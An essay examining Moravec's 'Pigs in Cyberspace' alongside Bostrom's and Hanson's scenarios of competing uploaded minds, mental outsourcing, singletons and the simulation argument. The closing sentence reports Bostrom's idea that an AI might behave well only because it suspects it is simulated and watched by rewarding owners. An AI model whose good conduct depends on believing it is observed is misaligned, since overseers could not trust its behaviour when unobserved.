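In the essay, robots spread through space and gradually turn it into computers, until all activity in their territory is part of some useful computation. To estimate how many minds would fit, Moravec assumed that a human mind needs less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage and allowed a thousand times as much for a simulated body and its surroundings.

- One person with surroundings: 10¹⁵ × 1,000 = 10¹⁸ bits
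- A city of a million people: 10¹⁸ × 10⁶ = 10²⁴ bits
- The solar system, if every 100 atoms store one bit: 10⁵⁶ ÷ 100 = 10⁵⁴ bits
- Cities that fit in the solar system: 10⁵⁴ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10³⁰

That is 100 million cities for every star in the visible universe. Moravec considered the storage figure conservative, because the physicist Jacob Bekenstein had calculated that the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte. Moravec then estimated that the visible universe could hold 10⁵¹ cities, though his own figures multiply to 10⁵².

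The estimate covers only storage, and running a city also takes power. Almost all the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so building the whole memory would use up the main source of power. If engineers kept the Sun and captured all its light, they would have about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If each instruction erased one bit, using the least energy that physics allows at room temperature, they could run roughly 10³³ minds at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, about a thousandth of the number the memory could hold. Colder machines, or machines that avoid erasing bits, could run more minds on the same power.

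Even room for 10³⁶ minds would not end competition. Ten billion minds would reach that number after about 86 doublings, so a population that doubled every month would fill the solar system in just over seven years. In practice, the machines could not build computers that fast, and minds would compete for whatever computers existed.

By the same figures, a person's mind takes up only a thousandth of the storage Moravec allowed. The simulated body and surroundings take up the rest, and an AI could do without them.

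### What a human upload has to give up

The minds in Moravec's cyberspace work to pay for memory and computing time. Some turn raw matter into new computers, and others solve engineering problems or write programs that customers can add to their own minds. Agents find deals for a commission, banks store and lend resources, and artists make things that a few customers value. Minds that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others, as companies do.

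Moravec argued that an uploaded human mind would be at a disadvantage against an AI because it would need at least the illusion of a body. He noted that people who float in a dark, silent tank begin to hallucinate after about 12 hours. An AI would not need a body, and his example was a chess program, which works on a compact mathematical description of the game that leaves out the wooden pieces and the opponent's stare.

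Before an upload could deal with anything in cyberspace, a program would have to turn it into something the upload could see or touch. Another program might appear as an animal or a demon, a file as a book, and an account as a heap of gold coins. The upload's brain model would then have to turn these images back into the abstract information it needed. Both steps would take computing power, and the upload's AI competitors could skip them.

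In Moravec's forecast, an uploaded mind would economize first on its body. Simpler programs would replace the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and would produce only the details the upload would notice. The upload would still experience places, colours and faces. But it would remain less efficient than the AIs, so it might buy thinking programs from them to replace its own mental processes, a few at a time. The final mind might have great clarity and understanding, but in Moravec's view it would no longer be human in any sense. He thought a few uploads might escape this by selling human-flavoured art.

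Moravec's robot surgeon also replaces a mind in small steps, and the patient survives. But the surgeon's programs do the same job as the tissue they replace, whereas the upload buys programs because they work better. Gradual replacement therefore does not guarantee that any of the original mind lasts. Moravec could say that a person can survive without remaining human, but that is hard to defend under his theory that a person is a pattern, because the pattern has changed.

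The pressure may also be weaker than he assumed, because simulating a body may take little computation compared with simulating a brain. Video games already show convincing landscapes on home computers, while Sandberg and Bostrom's Roadmap puts the simplest plausible brain emulation at 10¹⁸ operations a second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that emulations could work in mountaintop palaces because virtual reality can cost so little. If so, giving up the body would save hardly any computation, and the larger savings would come from removing the brain tissue that interprets the senses.

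Moravec's upload also rents its memory. An upload that owned enough computers could live off that property and keep its body and its human mind. Moravec's market has no such owners, although his retired people on Earth live in much the same way, on taxes paid by companies.

### Would the machines go on competing?

Moravec presented the essay at a NASA conference in 1993. According to notes by Marc Millis of NASA's Lewis Research Center, printed with the essay, Moravec assumed that the machines would keep a competitive drive because people would have designed them to dominate markets. Audience members questioned this, suggesting that minds far beyond human understanding might not keep such a drive and that practically immortal minds might have no instinct to survive. They also wondered whether a merged mind would turn into a bureaucracy, with too many layers of internal communication to get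 anything done. Another suggestion was that machines would learn to give themselves pleasure and ignore everything else.

Moravec's argument requires only a few machines to be competitive. Suppose that 999 machines in every thousand are content with what they have, and one keeps copying itself. If the machine and its copies double in number every year, they outnumber the others within ten years. The audience's doubts would defeat the argument only if all the machines lost the drive to compete, or if the contented majority joined together to restrain the rest.

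In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala illustrated this loss of human traits with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh dishes. Because the RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect a cell, shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala expected minds to lose their human features in the same way once technology made those features unnecessary.

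The comparison shows how fast unused parts can disappear, but not which parts of a mind would be unused. Selection in Spiegelman's dish favored only copying. But an upload in Moravec's market has to sell something, so competition would preserve whatever its customers paid for.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, criticized what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better forms of life. He thought past progress might have been partly luck. Even if life on nearly every planet died out before intelligent observers evolved, the few observers who did evolve would still see a long record of progress in their own past.

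One of Nick Bostrom's two unhappy scenarios begins with uploaded people who make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and competition favours them. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because a specialist firm does it better. It hires a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out.

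| | Moravec | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Who is competing | A human upload and AIs that work more efficiently | Many copied uploads, as brain science and AI improve |
| Reason to change | Memory and computing time must be paid for | Less efficient uploads lose out |
| Early losses | Simulated body and interpretation of the senses | Skills such as arithmetic |
| Later losses | Innermost mental processes | Language and personal decisions |
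| Who supplies the replacements | AIs | Firms that sell mental modules |
| Result | Disembodied superminds, no longer human | Complex systems that may not be conscious |

Moravec and Bostrom describe the same economic logic. A mind buys a better part because its rivals will if it does not, and each purchase makes sense, but eventually nothing of the original is left. In Moravec's account there are still minds at the end, and he admired them. Bostrom imagined a rich and technologically brilliant society in which nobody feels anything. He did not mind machines replacing biological humans, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, but he thought it would be a disaster if no one was there to benefit.

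Bostrom compared the larger systems to companies and states, which people generally assume have no feelings beyond those of their members, and the smaller modules to ordinary software. These comparisons do not show that outsourcing would remove consciousness. Chalmers argued that a silicon copy would keep its experiences, but his argument offers little reassurance because outsourcing changes a mind's organization.

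Bostrom also allowed that the process might never get far. A mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. Minds would then stay roughly human in size and structure. He saw no strong reason to expect this, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

He cites *Mind Children* and *Robot* in a footnote to this passage as speculations about a future ecology of intelligent agents, so the general picture of competing minds has a documented link to Moravec. He does not mention "Pigs in Cyberspace" there or credit Moravec with the outsourcing argument, so that argument counts only as a resemblance to Moravec's work.

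### Minds that only work

In the other scenario, which Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and sport partly because these tastes helped their ancestors, but in a future economy the most successful minds might do dull, intense work without a break.

Evolution does sometimes favour extravagance. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and people may dance or tell jokes partly to show off similar qualities. Bostrom gave three reasons not to rely on this to preserve such traits in uploads. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would judge it more reliably than an audience, and with fewer resources. And some extravagant displays are worthless in themselves, as when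 Kwakiutl chiefs on the American Northwest coast competed by destroying their own wealth.

*Superintelligence* returned to both scenarios ten years later and considered whether hard-working emulations would at least be happy. In surveys, people today report being fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom thought this was weak evidence about emulations, because their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs to make them as productive as possible. The most productive mood might be eager enjoyment or an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He also thought that later machines might have no use for pleasure or pain.

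The Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander largely agreed. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he wrote that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another must remove everything that does not directly raise output, including love and hobbies. The title refers to Bostrom's description of a world without consciousness as a Disneyland without children. Alexander then offered a faint hope, which he called crackpottery. If the competing agents became tiny, fast and completely predictable, their activity might work like a new set of physical laws, and patterns within it might copy themselves and evolve, eventually into new conscious beings. This is possible, but it would not help anyone whose mind had already been stripped of these traits.

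Hanson disputed the judgement more than the forecast. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, a page from an online reading group on the book, he compares people who reject such futures to parents who disown their children. They may be right, he says, but they should first study how their descendants would live and what those descendants would think of us. This is good advice about emulations who enjoy their lives, but it does not apply to Bostrom's outsourcers, because a society with no conscious members has no point of view to consider.

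### The case for a single power

Bostrom distinguished two ways that minds that keep their leisure and human interests might lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose a human-like community spends part of its income on enjoyment and grows 9% a year, while a rival community that only works grows 10%. If they start with equal wealth, the human-like community has 29% of the total after a century and about 1% after five centuries. Yet after the first century it is about 5,500 times richer than when it started.

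On these figures, the human-like community is hardly harmed as long as its rivals respect its property. Bostrom doubted they would do so forever. He also thought there would be a great loss even if its property were secure, because the working minds would reach unclaimed resources first and use them for purposes nobody enjoyed.

He rejected trying to stop such minds from arising, because learning and enhancement can change people in unexpected ways and some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up their leisure. He preferred to change which minds succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep a full inner life, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most useful.

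A single country could not sustain these taxes and subsidies, because they would make it grow more slowly than rivals without them. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could do so, since it would have no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of powers, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely held that people enforced it everywhere. He conceded that creating one might make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely.

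A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed a less centralized arrangement. The law would treat all copies of one person as a single citizen unit, with one vote and a fixed share of a basic income. Copying would then make only that unit poorer, and nobody else would have to compete with the extra copies. Another reader replied that something must stop efficient units from robbing the others, and that assuming a power able to enforce any law means assuming a singleton again.

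The subsidies also work only if officials can recognize the minds they mean to protect. A stripped mind could claim the money by keeping a cheap module that talked convincingly about music and friendship. The support for helpful machines in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* likewise has to reach the right minds to work. Sotala expected every attempt at a singleton to fail, but gave no argument for this.

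### Are human minds too tangled to redesign?

Hanson's uploads face the same competition but keep their human character, because people learn to copy brains before they understand them. The summary of Hanson's *The Age of Em* says that engineers will be able to make only a limited set of small adjustments to emulations. It also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive.

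Those assumptions block different parts of the process. Without capable AI, an upload has few thinking programs to buy, whereas Moravec's upload enters a market where AIs already sell them. If brains are tangled, an upload cannot remove the part that a purchased program would replace. AI's present lead over emulation has weakened the assumption about AI, while the other assumption concerns the brain itself.

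Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, defended the claim about tangled brains on the Extropians' mailing list. He asked readers to imagine dozens of old financial programs that do similar jobs, available only as machine code without the readable source code. Deriving a clean general design from them would be very hard, and he thought the brain posed the same problem. Old software also becomes harder to change as programmers patch it, and attempts to restructure it have had limited success.

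His opponent, Rafal Smigrodzki, thought the comparison was misleading. People write financial software line by line, but a brain organizes itself from a fairly small set of principles and stores most of its detail as memories. Engineers who learned the principles could build a generic mind, keep a person's important memories, and discard the rest. He argued that the brain has separable parts, citing devices that read signals through a few hundred electrodes and move a limb, bypassing the spinal cord and the cerebellum.

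Hanson answered that one such example does not show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows how many further details the supposed principles need to work. He was right about the example, because a device that bypasses a damaged route shows only that engineers can read the brain's commands from outside, not that the rest of the brain would work as well without the bypassed part.

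Using a tool also doesn't require removing part of a mind. A lawyer can use a calculator without losing the neurons that do arithmetic. An upload can likewise hire an arithmetic service and still run its whole brain model, so outsourcing removes part of its mind only if it stops paying to run that part.

### What evidence would settle it

The outcome of the dispute would depend on how much useful work a mind loses when engineers remove or replace part of it. Suppose an upload costs $3,000 a year to run. If removing a fifth of the model cut its running cost by a fifth and its output by only 5%, the same work would cost about $2,530, and the reduced copies would displace the complete ones. If output fell by 30%, the same work would cost about $3,430, and complete minds would outcompete the reduced ones. Neuroscientists would need to measure this loss for many parts of the brain and many kinds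 of job.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. In 2014 doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one and could walk and talk, though unsteadily and with slurred speech. So a person can do without a large part of the brain, at least if it is missing from birth. Leaving the cerebellum out of an emulation might save little computation, however, because most of its neurons are tiny and receive only a few connections each.

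A better test would exchange parts between two emulated brains. Bostrom's outsourcing requires that a module from one mind work in another after some training. With wiring maps of both a female and a male fruit fly, researchers could join the simulated visual system of one to the central brain of the other and see how much retraining the combination needed. Quick success would support Bostrom and Moravec. Fly brains vary far less between individuals than human brains do, so failure in flies would be strong evidence for Hanson.

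Artificial networks weaken Hanson's case in another way, because engineers can shrink them without understanding them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1. R1 has 671 billion adjustable values, and the smaller models have between 1.5 and 70 billion. They were trained on text that R1 produced, and they kept much of its skill at mathematics. Owners of emulations could do something similar by copying a worker, altering the copies, and keeping the one that was cheapest to run and still did the job. Hanson himself mentioned in 1994 that experimenters could rerun crude changes to an upload from identical starting points.

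A process like this preserves only what somebody tests. If the test is a day of contract drafting, a copy that no longer loves music will pass. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* predicts that people will at first decide which AI systems get computers. If people also decide this for uploads, the uploads' human traits will last as long as the owners of the hardware want them or cannot find a way to do without them.

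Hanson and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to about how long the era of human-like emulations would last. Bostrom calls it "a very brief interlude", because millions or more copies of the best researchers, many running very fast, would be working on something better. Hanson also accepts that it might last only a year or two, but he counts time as the emulations experience it, and two years at a thousand times human speed would feel like two thousand years.

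### History replayed

Moravec's essay goes on to consider what happens after humans disappear. Superminds would think about people roughly as often as people think about particular bacteria. But if one of them recalled a human event in enough detail, Moravec argued, the people in it would be as alive as anyone. Some replays would be accurate, and others would be altered or invented. The superminds would be so powerful that even a tiny fraction of their effort would replay the whole of human history many times. He concluded that the present is almost certainly such a replay, probably of something that never happened.

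In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", published in 2003, Bostrom turned a similar thought into an explicit argument. He asked what fraction of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Call the fraction of civilizations that reach a very advanced stage *f*, the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors *g*, and the average number of simulated histories that each of these runs *N*. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is

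*fgN* ÷ (*fgN* + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in a thousand reaches the advanced stage, that one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulated histories, and that each of these runs a billion. Then *fgN* is 1,000, and 99.9% of all such people are simulated. A billion is a modest figure, since Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could run the entire mental history of humankind by using at most a millionth of its power for one second.

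Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations become able to simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that do run such simulations, or almost everyone like us is in one. With no strong evidence for any of them, he suggested dividing our belief roughly equally among the three. Moravec had in effect assumed that the first two were false.

Competition in Moravec's market is a reason to doubt one of those assumptions. Minds that have to give up their bodies to pay for memory would not use it to replay the Middle Ages unless somebody paid them. Some might be rich enough to do it for pleasure, and others might simulate people in order to study or predict them. But the harsher the competition, the fewer replays there would be, and a universe of Bostrom's mindless outsourcers might contain none. A singleton could run as many as it liked, though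 it could also ban them.

Bostrom's 2003 paper, like his 1998 one, takes its low estimate of a brain's computing power from Moravec. The documented link is therefore about hardware, and the paper's replays only resemble Moravec's. Moravec had also said that people cannot tell from the inside whether they are simulated, and suggested that they "wallow in the scenery". Hanson gave more practical advice in "How to Live in a Simulation", a 2001 article responding to an early version of Bostrom's argument. He wrote that people who might be simulated should try to be entertaining and keep the famous people around them happy, because whoever runs the simulation may be watching for their sake. Bostrom applied the idea to machines in *Superintelligence*, where he suggested that an AI might behave well if it thought it could be in a simulation whose owners would reward it.
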